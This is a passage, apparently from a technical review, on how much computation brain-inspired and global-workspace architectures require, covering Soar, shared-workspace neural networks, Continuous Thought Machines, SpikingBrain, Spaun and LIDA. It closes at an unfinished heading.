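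The number of tokens per decision did not rise, but the time per decision rose from 1.28 seconds to about 1.75, and the researchers could not explain the increase. Learning was still worthwhile, because the number of decisions needed for a problem fell sharply at first and then more slowly.

Doorenbos (1993), in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, tested larger programs and found that each change to working memory affected more rules as the total number of rules grew. Studies in the 1980s had found no such increase, but they used hand-written programs with only about 100 to 1,000 rules. With 100,000 learned rules, most of the affected rules can't fire, but standard Rete still has to check them, so it slows down in proportion to their number.

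Doorenbos solved most of this problem by disconnecting parts of the network that can't currently produce a match. If nothing is broken in the kitchen, the program disconnects the step that looks for broken items and reconnects it when something breaks. In *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (1994), he reported that five of seven test systems learned over 100,000 rules without a significant increase in matching work. In his 1995 thesis, he found that the improved algorithm was about 100 times faster than standard Rete with that many rules. Only one system still slowed down steadily as it learned, and much less than before.

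All these gains were on serial computers. Giving each rule its own processor could also have kept the matching time from rising, as Doorenbos acknowledges, but it would have required 100,000 processors, most of them making useless checks. His method removes those checks, which reduces the total work.

### The serial decision and the 50-millisecond limit

Laird reports that Soar now makes a decision within the roughly 50 milliseconds needed for real-time behaviour, even with millions of items in long-term memory. Some systems have reacted in real time while holding tens of millions of rules, facts or past episodes. The 1992 program, with about 12,000 rules, was at least 25 times too slow, though much of that difference must come from faster computers.

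Soar achieves this partly by keeping working memory small. Matching takes much longer as working memory grows, so Soar stores facts and past experiences separately and retrieves one only when a rule triggers its retrieval. For past experiences, it stores only the changes from one moment to the next. Its visual system also passes on only the properties and relations the program has requested. Retrieving past experiences still becomes slower as they accumulate. Soar also apparently still lets one rule match many objects, so a badly written program could exceed the limit.

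Selecting one operator at a time also reduces computation, because Soar doesn't have to check whether several operators would interfere with each other. Ten candidates would require checking 45 pairs, and 100 would require 4,950. Selecting a single operator also limits how much working memory changes before the next cycle, which leaves less work for Rete because it processes only the changes. The small number of changes limited the speed-up from parallel hardware, but it also keeps the work manageable for a serial computer.

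But a serial decision can't limit the matching that comes before it. A chunk that is slow to match delays Soar before it selects an operator, so only restrictions on the rules or on working memory can prevent the delay. Selecting one operator at a time may also require more cycles to finish a task. None of these experiments ran the same architecture with and without the serial decision, so they can't show how much total work it saves.

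## Experiments on trained networks whose modules share a workspace

The modules of a neural network can learn what to send each other, whereas a Soar programmer decides what the initial rules may write into working memory. Researchers can train similar modules with and without a workspace and compare them. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, and only a few measure how much computation the brain-like parts add.

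### How modules write and read

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced the pairwise exchange of information between a network's modules with a shared store of a few slots. In some of their networks, each module is a small recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next. Others are Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, where each position in the input, such as a patch of an image, counts as a module.

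Modules write to the slots and read from them using attention, a learned way of mixing items according to relevance. Suppose module i has the state hᵢ and slot j has the contents mⱼ, both lists of numbers. For writing, the network computes a query qⱼ from each slot, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each module. The better a module's key matches a slot's query, the more of its value goes into the slot:

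mⱼ ← Σᵢ aⱼᵢvᵢ, where aⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the length of the keys. The weights for a slot add up to 1, so one module can gain influence only if others lose it. If three modules have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the slot are 67, 24 and 9 percent. In a stricter version, only the modules with the highest scores may write to the slot. If two may write, the shares become 73, 27 and 0 percent. A gate then blends the result with the slot's old contents, so information can persist.

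For reading, the modules supply the queries, and each slot supplies a key and a value wⱼ:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼwⱼ

The network computes the weights bᵢⱼ in the same way, except that they add up to 1 over the slots. Every module reads at every step, including those that failed to write.

### Accuracy and the missing timings

Goyal and colleagues tested the workspace on several visual tasks. In two of them, detecting equilateral triangles and answering questions about coloured shapes, Transformers with a workspace learned faster and became more accurate than ordinary ones. They also compared networks of ten recurrent modules with and without a workspace on 36 pairs of Atari games, training each network on one game and then on the other. The median score with a workspace was 13 percent higher on the first game and 11 percent higher on the second.

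The workspace brought only a tiny gain in a task where the network had to track a hidden object through a video. An ordinary Transformer located the object 70.8 percent of the time, while the workspace versions did so 71.1 and 71.3 percent of the time, differences no larger than the reported uncertainty. A Set Transformer, which also passes information through a small bottleneck but doesn't keep the bottleneck's contents from layer to layer, reached 65.3 percent.

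The number of slots mattered much more in a task about bouncing balls. The table shows how well the network separated the balls from each other (1 is perfect) and its error in predicting their movement.

| Communication | Separation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
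| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With ten slots, most of the benefit disappeared. A small workspace therefore gave better accuracy and needed fewer messages, but a designer would have to find the right size by trial and error.

Goyal and colleagues argue that the computation their method needs grows linearly with the number of modules, whereas for pairwise attention it grows quadratically. They report that their own model took about six hours to train on one graphics chip for the simpler visual tasks and two days for the bouncing balls, but they don't support their argument with a timing comparison.

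Their task descriptions allow a rough estimate of how much computation the workspace avoids. In the triangle task, the Transformer has 257 positions, 256 for image patches and one for the answer. Pairwise attention computes 66,049 scores per layer, while writing to and reading from eight workspace slots takes 4,112, about a sixteenth as many. Total computation would fall by much less, because with the layer sizes they give, scoring and mixing the pairs takes only about a fifth of a layer's multiplications. Most of the rest is work each position does on its own.

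The video-tracking Transformer has only ten positions, too few for an eight-slot workspace to reduce communication, so any benefit in that task must come from better coordination. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains elsewhere, because applying ordinary attention twice in every layer did worse than the workspace on the questions about shapes.

### A language model with separate memories

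Higher accuracy doesn't show whether the modules use what they read from the workspace. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* examines this in AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a very small language model with 6.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its modules can exchange information only through the workspace, so researchers can trace every route between them.

AFGW answers questions about small worlds of four people, four objects and four places. One module reads only who holds what, for example "The holder of football is Jeff." Another reads only where people are, for example "Jeff is in the room." Two more modules have no memory to read and only compete for the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to combine facts from two memories, because no single module can read both.

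The network processes each token, a word or part of a word, in four rounds. In every round, the two reading modules search their memories, all four modules update their states, and each writes a packet of 640 numbers. The network weights the packets against one another and against an empty option, and every module receives the weighted mixture in the next round. After the fourth round, the module responsible for the type of question asked supplies the answer.

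One token therefore takes 4 × 4 = 16 module updates. The states reset after each token, so a one-word answer and the marker that ends it take 32 updates. The four updates within a round can happen at once, but the rounds must run in order, so running the modules in parallel could make this part at most four times faster. A hand-written program could find the football with two lookups. Half of AFGW's updates are to the modules without any facts.

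### Transplanting a message

The four main models correctly answered 98 percent of the questions that needed both memories. When the researchers switched the workspace off, accuracy on these questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, to between 21 and 27 percent, while accuracy on questions that needed one memory fell by at most 2.3 points. The best guesses from the answering module's own memory would have scored 46 to 53 percent on the questions that needed both, so training had made the models more dependent on the workspace than the design required.

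The module that tracks who holds the football might send the name "Jeff", which the location module then uses to look up where Jeff is. Or it might send the final answer, which the location module passes on. Switching off the channel would ruin the answer in both cases, so it doesn't show which one is happening.

To tell them apart, the researchers ran the model on one world and replaced a message with one from another. In the first world, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer after the transplant shows what the location module did:

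| Use of the transplanted message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on the answer from the second world | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

The models gave the "hospital" kind of answer in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without a transplant. The message worked by changing what the location module looked up. When the researchers left the transplanted message in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original output returned in all but one case. Installing only the changed queries reproduced the transplant's effect, again in all but one case.

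This is good evidence that the modules combine information, at least in worlds this simple. The result also held, without retraining, in worlds with twice as many people, objects and places. The researchers checked the test on small networks built either to pass answers on or to combine facts, and it identified the computation correctly in all 4,096 cases.

Some features of global workspace theory were unnecessary for combining facts. Models with fixed, equal weights for all packets, and therefore no competition, were practically as accurate as the main models. Versions with direct messages between modules also combined facts. The broadcast reached several modules at once in a variant with three receiving modules, which held facts about places, colours and access rights. One transplanted packet led all three to give the predicted answer in 84 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent without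 it.

### Going around the workspace

A network can have several modules and a competitive broadcast but still compute its answers within one module. The researchers trained two models, each with four modules, four rounds and a competitive broadcast, but let one module read every record. Both models answered all 8,192 test questions correctly. Replacing the broadcast with one from another question changed none of the 2,048 outputs tested, because the module that read every record did both lookups itself. The other modules' updates and the broadcasts were therefore almost entirely wasted computation, which could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

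In another experiment, the researchers added a direct route between the two reading modules, which added only 1.4 percent more parameters. When both routes were available throughout training, the models did not use the new one. To force them to learn it, the researchers switched off the workspace for half of the training examples. The two models trained this way answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions with both routes working, and switching off the workspace during testing reduced those totals by only 22 and 6.

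The networks still used the workspace, even though they could do without it. Transplanting a message moved 76 and 134 answers to the combined result, while random changes of the same size moved only 3 and 2. A designer who cares only about accuracy could probably remove the workspace from these models to save computation. If the aim is to reproduce the function that global workspace theory describes, removing it would be a more serious loss than one would judge from accuracy alone.

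The paper does not compare AFGW's speed with that of a standard network. Its smaller training runs took about 21 minutes each, so computing time was hardly a concern at that size.

### Workspaces that arise in ordinary language models

Designers may not need to add a workspace. In *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for one in pretrained models that were not designed to have one. According to *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, they used a method called a Jacobian lens to identify a small set of internal representations that the model can put into words. These representations had several functional hallmarks of a global workspace, including use by later computations.

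If they are right, such a workspace requires no extra modules, rounds or messages when the model runs, because it is part of the computation the model already does. The reason to add a separate workspace would then be control over the routes information takes. AFGW's designers know where its workspace is and can block every other route. In a pretrained Transformer, a candidate workspace shares a stream of numbers with all the model's other computation, so information may reach the same destination by routes that bypass the workspace.

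Nobody has yet applied the transplant test to the representations that Gurnee and colleagues found, but the AFGW researchers tried a version on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with about 220 times as many parameters as AFGW. The model named an object's owner and then had to find that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the internal representation of a different name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. An ordinary Transformer can evidently use a passed-on name to direct a lookup. But the researchers chose the name as the carrier in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model has a general workspace.

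### Continuous Thought Machines

Other designers use the timing of neural activity. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that processes even a still image over a series of internal steps, or ticks. At each tick, the neurons exchange signals through shared connections. Each neuron then feeds its recent inputs, typically the last 10 to 100, into its own small network to compute its next output. How strongly pairs of neurons synchronise over time determines which parts of the image the model attends to and what it predicts.

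Every part of this adds computation or memory. A neuron's private network with H hidden units that reads M past inputs needs roughly MH + H weights. With M = 25 and H = 32, that is 832 weights per neuron, and most of them are multiplied at every tick. A standard unit applies a fixed function that needs no weights of its own.

Darlow and colleagues compared the Continuous Thought Machine with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Both had the same number of parameters and ran for 50 ticks, but the Continuous Thought Machine took about 2.4 times as long per forward pass. The extra time must come from the private networks, the synchronisation measurements or less efficient code, since the number of ticks was the same. The Continuous Thought Machine was also more accurate, and its training was more stable.

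The ticks also add running time. Both recurrent models repeat their final layers 50 times, while a feed-forward network runs its final layers once, and each tick needs the result of the previous one. Darlow and colleagues call this sequential processing the main limitation of their design, because parallel hardware can't shorten it.

The value of extra ticks depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with more kinds of image, the number of ticks made little difference to accuracy. It mattered far more when the network had to compute running parity. In this task, the network receives a list of 64 values and must work out at each position whether the number of negative values so far is odd or even. Some runs with 75 or 100 ticks reached 100 percent accuracy, while the best LSTM averaged 67 percent, but the results varied a lot with the random starting weights.

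The model would need much more computation if it measured synchronisation for every pair of neurons. The version for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 4,096 neurons and about 8.4 million pairs, counting each neuron's pairing with itself. Hannagan (2026) reports in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* that it tracks only 8,196 randomly chosen pairs for predictions and 2,048 for directing attention, or about one pair in 800 in total. Even so, 98 percent of the neurons contribute to the prediction.

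The ImageNet model could probably save more computation. Most images reach a certainty of 0.8 in fewer than ten ticks, but the released model cannot stop early, so it always runs all 50. Stopping at ten would remove four fifths of the recurrent computation for those images, with some risk of keeping a wrong early answer.

Hannagan also found that the model attends to the parts of most images in a similar order. Giving each image the attention queries computed for another image reduced accuracy only from 72.3 to 67.5 percent, while keeping the first query throughout reduced it to 48 percent. The network's attention has to shift, but the network may not have to compute a new sequence of queries for every image. A fixed sequence could replace some of that computation, although the neurons would still have to go through the ticks one by one.

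### SpikingBrain

Brain-inspired models can also be faster than standard ones. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted an existing Transformer with 7 billion parameters into a model with spiking neurons and a different form of attention. Given a prompt of 4 million tokens, the converted model produced its first token more than 100 times faster than the Transformer.

The new attention explains the speed. In an ordinary Transformer, each token attends to all the tokens before it, or about 8 trillion pairs for a prompt of this length. In half of SpikingBrain's attention layers, each token attends only to about the last 4,000, which cuts the number of pairs about 500-fold. The other layers use linear attention, which compresses all the tokens so far into a fixed-size summary, updated once per token. Pan and colleagues compare this to human memory, but the saving comes from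 doing fewer comparisons.

The spikes contribute little on a graphics chip. Pan and colleagues rejected Hodgkin-Huxley neurons as too slow for language models and found that even leaky integrate-and-fire neurons made training complex and unstable. They therefore removed the leak. Their neurons convert an activation into a whole number of spikes in one step, and a graphics chip processes this count as an ordinary integer. Only event-driven hardware would need to expand it into a train of spikes, with 69 percent of the positions empty.

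In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report the effects of attention, number format and spikes in more detail for a newer model with 5 billion parameters. The model retains over 95 percent of the average performance of the Transformer it came from.

| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse and linear attention | First token, 4 million-token prompt | 10.1 times faster |
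| Sparse and linear attention | First token, 512,000-token prompt | 4.5 times faster |
| Sparse and linear attention | Each later token, same prompt | 1.12 times faster |
| Eight-bit floating-point numbers | First token, 250,000-token prompt | 2.5 times faster |
| Spike coding | Simulated chip at 500 MHz | 46.5 percent less power |

The newer model gains less at 4 million tokens partly because it keeps more exact information. A quarter of its attention layers store every earlier token and select the most relevant blocks. To select them, the model compares each token with a summary of every earlier block, so some of the work still grows with the square of the prompt's length. The speed-up also applies mainly to reading a long prompt, since the model generates later tokens only 12 percent faster.

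The power saving from spikes is a simulation result, compared with a chip that uses eight-bit integers. About 64 percent of the places in the new model's spike trains are empty, but this doesn't reduce the number of operations by 64 percent. For example, if each eight-bit number became a train with eight places, about three would contain a spike, so about three additions would replace one multiplication. The saving then depends on additions needing much less energy than multiplications, and on the chip using almost no energy for the empty places.

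## Spaun, a cognitive architecture built from spiking neurons

Spaun is a brain model that sees digits through a simulated eye, writes its answers with a simulated arm, and does most of the processing in between with 2.5 million spiking neurons. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada introduced it in 2012. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) says that earlier groups had simulated far more neurons, but none had connected such a simulation to a variety of specific behaviours. Spaun combines a cognitive architecture with simulated neurons, so its running time gives some idea of how much computation the combination needs.

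### Parts and tasks

Spaun has about 8 billion connections and uses simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It models about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that neuroscientists distinguish in the brain. Eliasmith explains in *Building a Behaving Brain* that the group chose areas that would provide a rich set of functions while keeping the model tractable.

One part of Spaun processes images, another stores items in working memory, and another controls the arm. Five smaller subsystems turn images into concepts, find relations between items, evaluate rewards, extract items from memory and prepare movements. A model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, monitors the other parts and selects the next action. It carries out that action by changing which parts can send information to each other.

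An experimenter starts a task by showing Spaun the letter A and a number.

| Code | Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy a drawing | A handwritten 4 | A 4 in the same style |
| A1 | Recognise a digit | A handwritten 3 | A 3 in Spaun's usual writing |
| A2 | Gamble | Three options with different chances of reward | The best option, learned by trial |
| A3 | Remember a list | 3 2 4 3 5 | 3 2 4 3 5 |
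| A4 | Count | Start at 3, count 2 | 5 |
| A5 | Answer a question | 4 3 8 6: what is in position 4? | 6 |
| A6 | Complete a pattern of symbols | 0014 → 14, 0094 → 94, 0074 → ? | 74 |
| A7 | Reason about a series | 1, 11, 111; 4, 44, 444; 5, 55, ? | 555 |

The tasks share most of their neurons, so adding a task can take very little extra computation. The supplement to *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* reports that the reasoning task accounts for only 900 neurons. An additional working memory network would need about 200,000.

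Spaun recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits, compared with about 98 percent for people. On the reasoning task, its raw score was 75 percent. People choose from eight answers, whereas Spaun has to produce its own, so the group assumed that Spaun would have picked the right option in half the cases it got wrong. This raised its score to 88 percent, close to the human average of 89 percent on similar problems.

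### How Spaun remembers a list

Suppose Spaun sees A3 and then the digits 4, 3 and 2. The code A3 makes the basal ganglia route whatever comes next into working memory. When the 4 appears, the visual system compresses the image's 784 pixels into 50 numbers. Similar images give similar sets of numbers, and much of the original image can be recovered from its 50 numbers.

Eliasmith calls such a compressed representation a semantic pointer. In programming, a pointer is a short address that stands for a larger block of data. A semantic pointer is also short, but it keeps some information about what it stands for. Passing 50 numbers between brain areas takes far less computation than passing 784.

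Spaun then converts the visual pointer into one for the concept FOUR, which is the same for any handwriting. To record the order of the digits, it binds each concept to a pointer for its position and adds up the results:

memory = P₁ ⊗ FOUR + P₂ ⊗ THREE + P₃ ⊗ TWO

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which turns two lists of n numbers, v and w, into one list of the same length:

uᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼwᵢ₋ⱼ

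The subscripts wrap around at the ends. For example, binding (5, 7, 9) to (0, 1, 0) moves every number one place along to give (9, 5, 7), and moving them back recovers the original. Spaun's position pointers come from a random list of numbers, which lets several bound items share one memory without becoming completely mixed up.

When a question mark appears, the basal ganglia change the routes again. Spaun unbinds the first position and gets a noisy version of FOUR, which it matches to a known movement command. The motor system expands the command into forces at the arm's joints, and the arm writes a 4. Spaun then does the same for the other positions.

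Storing a longer list takes no more memory neurons, but the items interfere with each other more. Like people, Spaun remembers the beginning and end of a list best. In one comparison, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the model's 95 percent confidence intervals.

### The Neural Engineering Framework

The group built Spaun with the Neural Engineering Framework, a set of methods for turning equations into networks of spiking neurons. A group of N neurons represents a vector x, which is a list of D numbers. Each neuron has an encoder e, the direction in which x makes it fire most strongly, and receives the current

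αe·x + J

where α is the neuron's gain and J is a constant background current. Each neuron also has a decoder d, which is another list of D numbers. Multiplying every neuron's activity by its decoder and adding up the results gives an estimate of x.

For example, suppose two neurons represent a single number x and fire at 50 + 40x and 50 − 40x spikes per second. When x is 0.5, they fire at 70 and 30. With decoders of 1/80 and −1/80, the estimate of x is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. Real neurons respond less regularly, so the framework uses many of them and chooses the decoders that give the smallest average error.

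The connection weight from neuron i in one group to neuron j in the next is

ωᵢⱼ = αⱼdᵢ·eⱼ

The program can decode the D numbers from the first group, which takes ND operations, and encode them for the second group, which takes another ND, without calculating these weights. The total is 2ND instead of N², so the method saves computation whenever D is less than half of N.

With N = 10,000 and D = 100, a program that processes every connection at every step needs 100 million operations per step with separate weights, but only 2 million with encoders and decoders. The reduction is much smaller if the program processes connections only when neurons spike, as the table shows for one-millisecond steps.

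| | Separate weights | Encoders and decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 100 million | 2 million |
| Operations per step, all connections updated | 100 million | 2 million |
| Operations per step, 100 spikes per second | 10 million | 1.1 million |
| Operations per step, 1 spike per second | 100,000 | 1 million |

Separate weights need fewer operations when neurons fire below about ten spikes per second, because the encoding step takes a million operations no matter how few neurons spike. Spaun's neurons have maximum rates of 100 to 200 spikes per second and, according to the supplement, fire faster than one would expect from real neurons.

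The method also assumes that a connection between two groups carries only D numbers. Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues (2014) describe this in *Nengo* as a hypothesis about real synapses. If it is wrong, the saving makes the model less faithful to biology. A learning rule that changes each synapse independently would need the full set of weights. At four bytes each, the weights for Spaun's 8 billion connections would take up 32 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes the whole model occupied in 2012.

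### Solving for the weights

The Neural Engineering Framework calculates the decoders directly, using least squares, which minimises the average squared error, whereas most neural networks learn their weights gradually from examples. Spaun's designers used at most 5,000 sample points for each calculation. They estimate that this took several orders of magnitude less computation than learning the same function in a spiking network. The same method can find decoders for a function of x, such as its square, so a connection can perform a calculation as well as pass on a value.

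Solving for the decoders takes a number of operations proportional to N³, so large groups of neurons require a lot of computation. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2017) explain in *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator* that splitting a group into s smaller ones reduces the work by a factor of s². For example, 10,000 neurons in one group need about 10¹² operations, while 100 groups of 100 neurons need about 10⁸. However, having more groups increases the number of separate operations when the model runs.

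One disadvantage of least squares is that it can adjust only one layer's output weights at a time, whereas deep learning can adjust all of a model's parameters together (Rasmussen, 2018, *NengoDL*). Spaun's designers also accept that a brain could not calculate its weights this way. They had shown separately that a more biologically plausible rule could learn networks like Spaun's, but the finished model changes its weights only in the gambling task and can't learn completely new tasks.

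### Running times since 2012

In 2012, simulating one second of Spaun's activity took about 2.5 hours on a computing cluster, a real-time factor of 9,000. Showing Spaun the eight images for a list of three digits takes about 2.4 seconds of simulated time, so the program ran for about six hours before Spaun could start writing. One 50-millisecond cognitive cycle would have taken seven and a half minutes. Eliasmith says the supercomputer drew kilowatts of power. Even at one kilowatt, each simulated second would have used 9 million joules, while a human brain uses about 25 joules per second.

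Spaun's designers left out a lot of detail so that the model could run. They chose simple neurons to reduce computation. They left most of the visual system non-spiking because the extra 250,000 neurons would have made the model too large for the available computers. More neurons would have made the spiking more realistically irregular, but the designers judged that this would take too much computation.

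Spaun originally ran on Nengo 1.4, the group's own simulation software. Bekolay and colleagues rewrote the software as Nengo 2.0 and reported a 50-fold speedup on a model "on the scale of Spaun". That model had about half a million neurons, only a fifth as many as Spaun, and performed only circular convolution, one of Spaun's operations. It ran faster than real time on a graphics chip. A 50-fold speedup would have reduced Spaun's real-time factor to 180, but Nengo 2.0 could not yet run Spaun, which still relied on extensions written for Nengo 1.4.

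Gosmann and Eliasmith later timed a newer version of Spaun, which had almost 4 million neurons, on one computer with two four-core processors and a graphics chip.

| Software and hardware | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Standard Nengo, processors | 8,926 |
| Optimised Nengo, processors | 1,886 |
| OpenCL version, processors | 286 |
| OpenCL version, graphics chip | 66 |

The optimised program merges similar operations and puts their data next to each other in memory, which reduced the number of scheduled operations from about 997,000 to 161,000. The OpenCL version uses all the processor cores or the graphics chip. Better software and the graphics chip together made the same model run 135 times faster. The original model's real-time factor of 9,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a network like Spaun requires.

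SpiNNaker, the neuromorphic machine from Manchester, might be faster still. Mundy found in *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker* that the Neural Engineering Framework fits the machine badly. Without changes, Spaun would use a vast number of SpiNNaker's cores and still run slower than real time. He cut the cores needed for a central part of Spaun by a factor of 20, reduced the traffic between cores, and shrank the tables that direct messages. He concluded that these changes would let the whole model run in real time, which would be 9,000 times faster than in 2012.

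*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a larger version of Spaun with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks, which can process colour photographs, adapt its arm movements to unfamiliar forces and follow simple instructions. *How to build a brain* (Eliasmith, 2023) gives 6.3 million neurons and about 20 billion connections. Neurons and connections have both increased about 2.5-fold, so there are still about 3,200 connections per neuron. The real-time factor of 66 from 2017 appears to be the latest measurement for a complete Spaun, and it applies to a smaller version. In the summary of a talk about the larger version, Eliasmith still wished for efficient computers that could run such models in real time.

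### How much computation the neurons add

Nengo also has a "direct mode", which removes the neurons and computes the functions between groups exactly. This allows a rough comparison of Spaun with and without neurons. In the optimised program, one simulated second took 1,886 seconds with neurons and 1,800 without, so almost 4 million neurons added less than 5 percent to the running time.

Comparing against direct mode probably understates how much time simulating neurons adds, because direct mode has to run separate pieces of Python code for the connections, which is slow. In the OpenCL version, removing the neurons raised the time on the graphics chip from 66 to 2,607 seconds. A program written without neurons from the start could probably be far faster than either mode. For example, binding two lists of 500 numbers takes 250,000 multiplications. Repeating this for 1,000 time steps would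 take a quarter of a second at a billion operations per second. The optimised version of Nengo took 52 seconds with neurons and 22 seconds in direct mode.

Neural processing also introduces errors that ordinary arithmetic avoids. *Optimizing Semantic Pointer Representations for Symbol-Like Processing in Spiking Neural Networks* notes that noise accumulates with each operation on semantic pointers. Using more neurons can reduce the noise but requires more computation.

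### Adding detail to Spaun

Henry Markram, who led the detailed brain simulations in the European Union's Human Brain Project, said Spaun is "not a brain model" because its neurons are so simple. In response, *BioSpaun* (Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo, 2016) replaced the neurons in two parts of Spaun with a model that has 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel. If each compartment takes as many operations as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, each detailed neuron needs about 24,000 operations per millisecond, 6,000 times as many as a simple one.

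The detailed neurons did not make Spaun better at its tasks. Digit recognition accuracy stayed at 94 percent, and in a small test circuit the error roughly doubled, from 0.1 to 0.21. But the detailed neurons made it possible to simulate tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, which the original model lacks. Blocking half the channels in the visual area hardly affected digit recognition, while blocking 72 percent reduced accuracy to chance. When about 20 percent were blocked in a frontal area that keeps track of the current task, Spaun often lost that information before it finished counting.

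BioSpaun is a good example of the approach Eliasmith and Trujillo recommend for large brain models. They argue that a model should be closely tied to behaviour, and that its builders should be able to vary the level of detail rather than insist on one correct level. On this view, ion channels are worth simulating to explain the effect of a drug, but are a waste of computation in a model of list memory. Bekolay and colleagues cite Eliasmith and Trujillo when arguing that cognition may never emerge from detailed neurons connected according to biological statistics.

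Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) describe a different aim for the Human Brain Project, which is to build general-purpose simulators that can run many candidate models, including future ones. This makes sense if nobody knows in advance which details will matter. But researchers still have to choose which model to run, and they need a reason to include each detail.

### What an engineered model can explain

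Spaun's designers decided what each part should compute and then solved for weights that would make it do so. Its success at the eight tasks is therefore weak evidence that real brains perform them the same way. Another design could produce the same answers with different mechanisms. Spaun's concepts are also largely limited to the digits 0 to 9.

Eliasmith replies that the group took the time constants of the synapses from biological measurements and kept the same settings for every task. Spaun takes about 419 milliseconds per step when counting silently, within the human range of 344 ± 135, and its timing becomes more variable for longer counts, as it does in people. It also produced predictions that the group had not yet tested, such as that people will make more errors about items in the middle of a list, whichever kind of question they answer.

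These results are more persuasive than the task scores because the designers did not build them in directly. They are still only moderate evidence for Spaun's mechanisms, since many models would fit a human range that wide. They also don't show how much biological detail is necessary. BioSpaun shows that two areas can work with either simple or detailed neurons, but it doesn't show how few neurons would be enough for the same behaviour, or whether abilities that Spaun lacks would need more detail.

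Spaun's running times also don't provide a reliable estimate for a whole brain. A human brain has about 40,000 times as many neurons as the original Spaun, and a larger model might need new areas, longer semantic pointers or continuous learning. Any of these would change the computation needed per neuron, so multiplying the running time by 40,000 could give a badly wrong answer.

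## How machine consciousness architectures limit their cost

Most machine consciousness architectures contain no simulated neurons, so they avoid much of the computation that made Spaun slow. Many also pass only one item at a time through a central workspace, which limits how much the other modules have to process. Many designers report no running time, energy use or operation count, so the computational savings are often unclear.

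### One cycle of LIDA

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) as an implementation of global workspace theory. It grew out of IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors. In *The Mind According to LIDA*, Franklin divides each cognitive cycle into three phases: understanding, attending, and acting and learning.

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to wash a plate when a kettle starts whistling. In the understanding phase, many small detectors respond in parallel to edges, colours and sounds, and activate nodes that stand for the plate, a cup and the kettle. The nodes bring up related memories, such as the kettle boiling over last week. LIDA combines all this into a model of the current situation.

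In the attending phase, small independent pieces of code called attention codelets search the model for different kinds of content, such as loud noises or objects related to the robot's goal. They group related items into coalitions, which compete for the global workspace. If the kettle has an activation of 0.8, the plate 0.5 and the cup 0.2, the kettle wins and LIDA broadcasts it to the other modules.

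In the last phase, procedural memory responds to the broadcast with possible actions, such as turning off the stove or lifting the kettle, and LIDA selects one. Meanwhile, other memories learn from the same broadcast.

Suppose the model of the situation has 200 items, the architecture has 50 attention codelets and 1,000 possible actions, and the winning coalition has five items. Each check, comparison or delivery counts as one operation in the table.

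| Step | With a workspace | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Codelets search the model | 10,000 | 0 |
| Picking one of 50 coalitions | 49 | 0 |
| Broadcast to ten modules | 10 | 0 |
| Checking every action against the content | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 15,059 | 200,000 |

In this example, selecting one coalition reduces the work 13-fold. The reduction is larger if actions depend on combinations of items, because 200 items form 19,900 pairs and five items form only ten. In *LIDA*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues cite a similar argument that agents need attention because the number of combinations of memories, percepts and actions can be extremely high, while an agent's resources are limited. However, an efficient matcher such as Rete would skip many of these checks even without a workspace, so the real reduction could be much smaller.

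Franklin estimates that a cycle takes 300 to 600 milliseconds in people. About ten cycles start every second, so three to six are in progress at any time. Only the broadcasts have to happen one after another. Overlapping the cycles lets LIDA select about ten actions per second instead of two or three, but it doesn't give a serial computer more time, because the cycles share one processor. A processor that performs a billion operations per second can perform about 100 million for each cycle, however long the cycle lasts.

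LIDA is built from nodes and does not simulate neurons. Franklin interprets a node as a pattern that the activity of a group of neurons settles into, for example when an animal recognises a smell. Simulating 10,000 integrate-and-fire neurons for 100 milliseconds would take about 4 million operations, whereas updating one node takes only a few. Communication doesn't take much computation either, because almost all of LIDA's processing is local and the broadcast is the only step that reaches nearly every module.

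Franklin's summary gives no running time for the software, which at that point implemented only part of the model. His group used the software to build agents that reproduce the results of psychological experiments. The timing of these agents shows whether the model fits human data, but not how much computation the model needs.

### Vector LIDA

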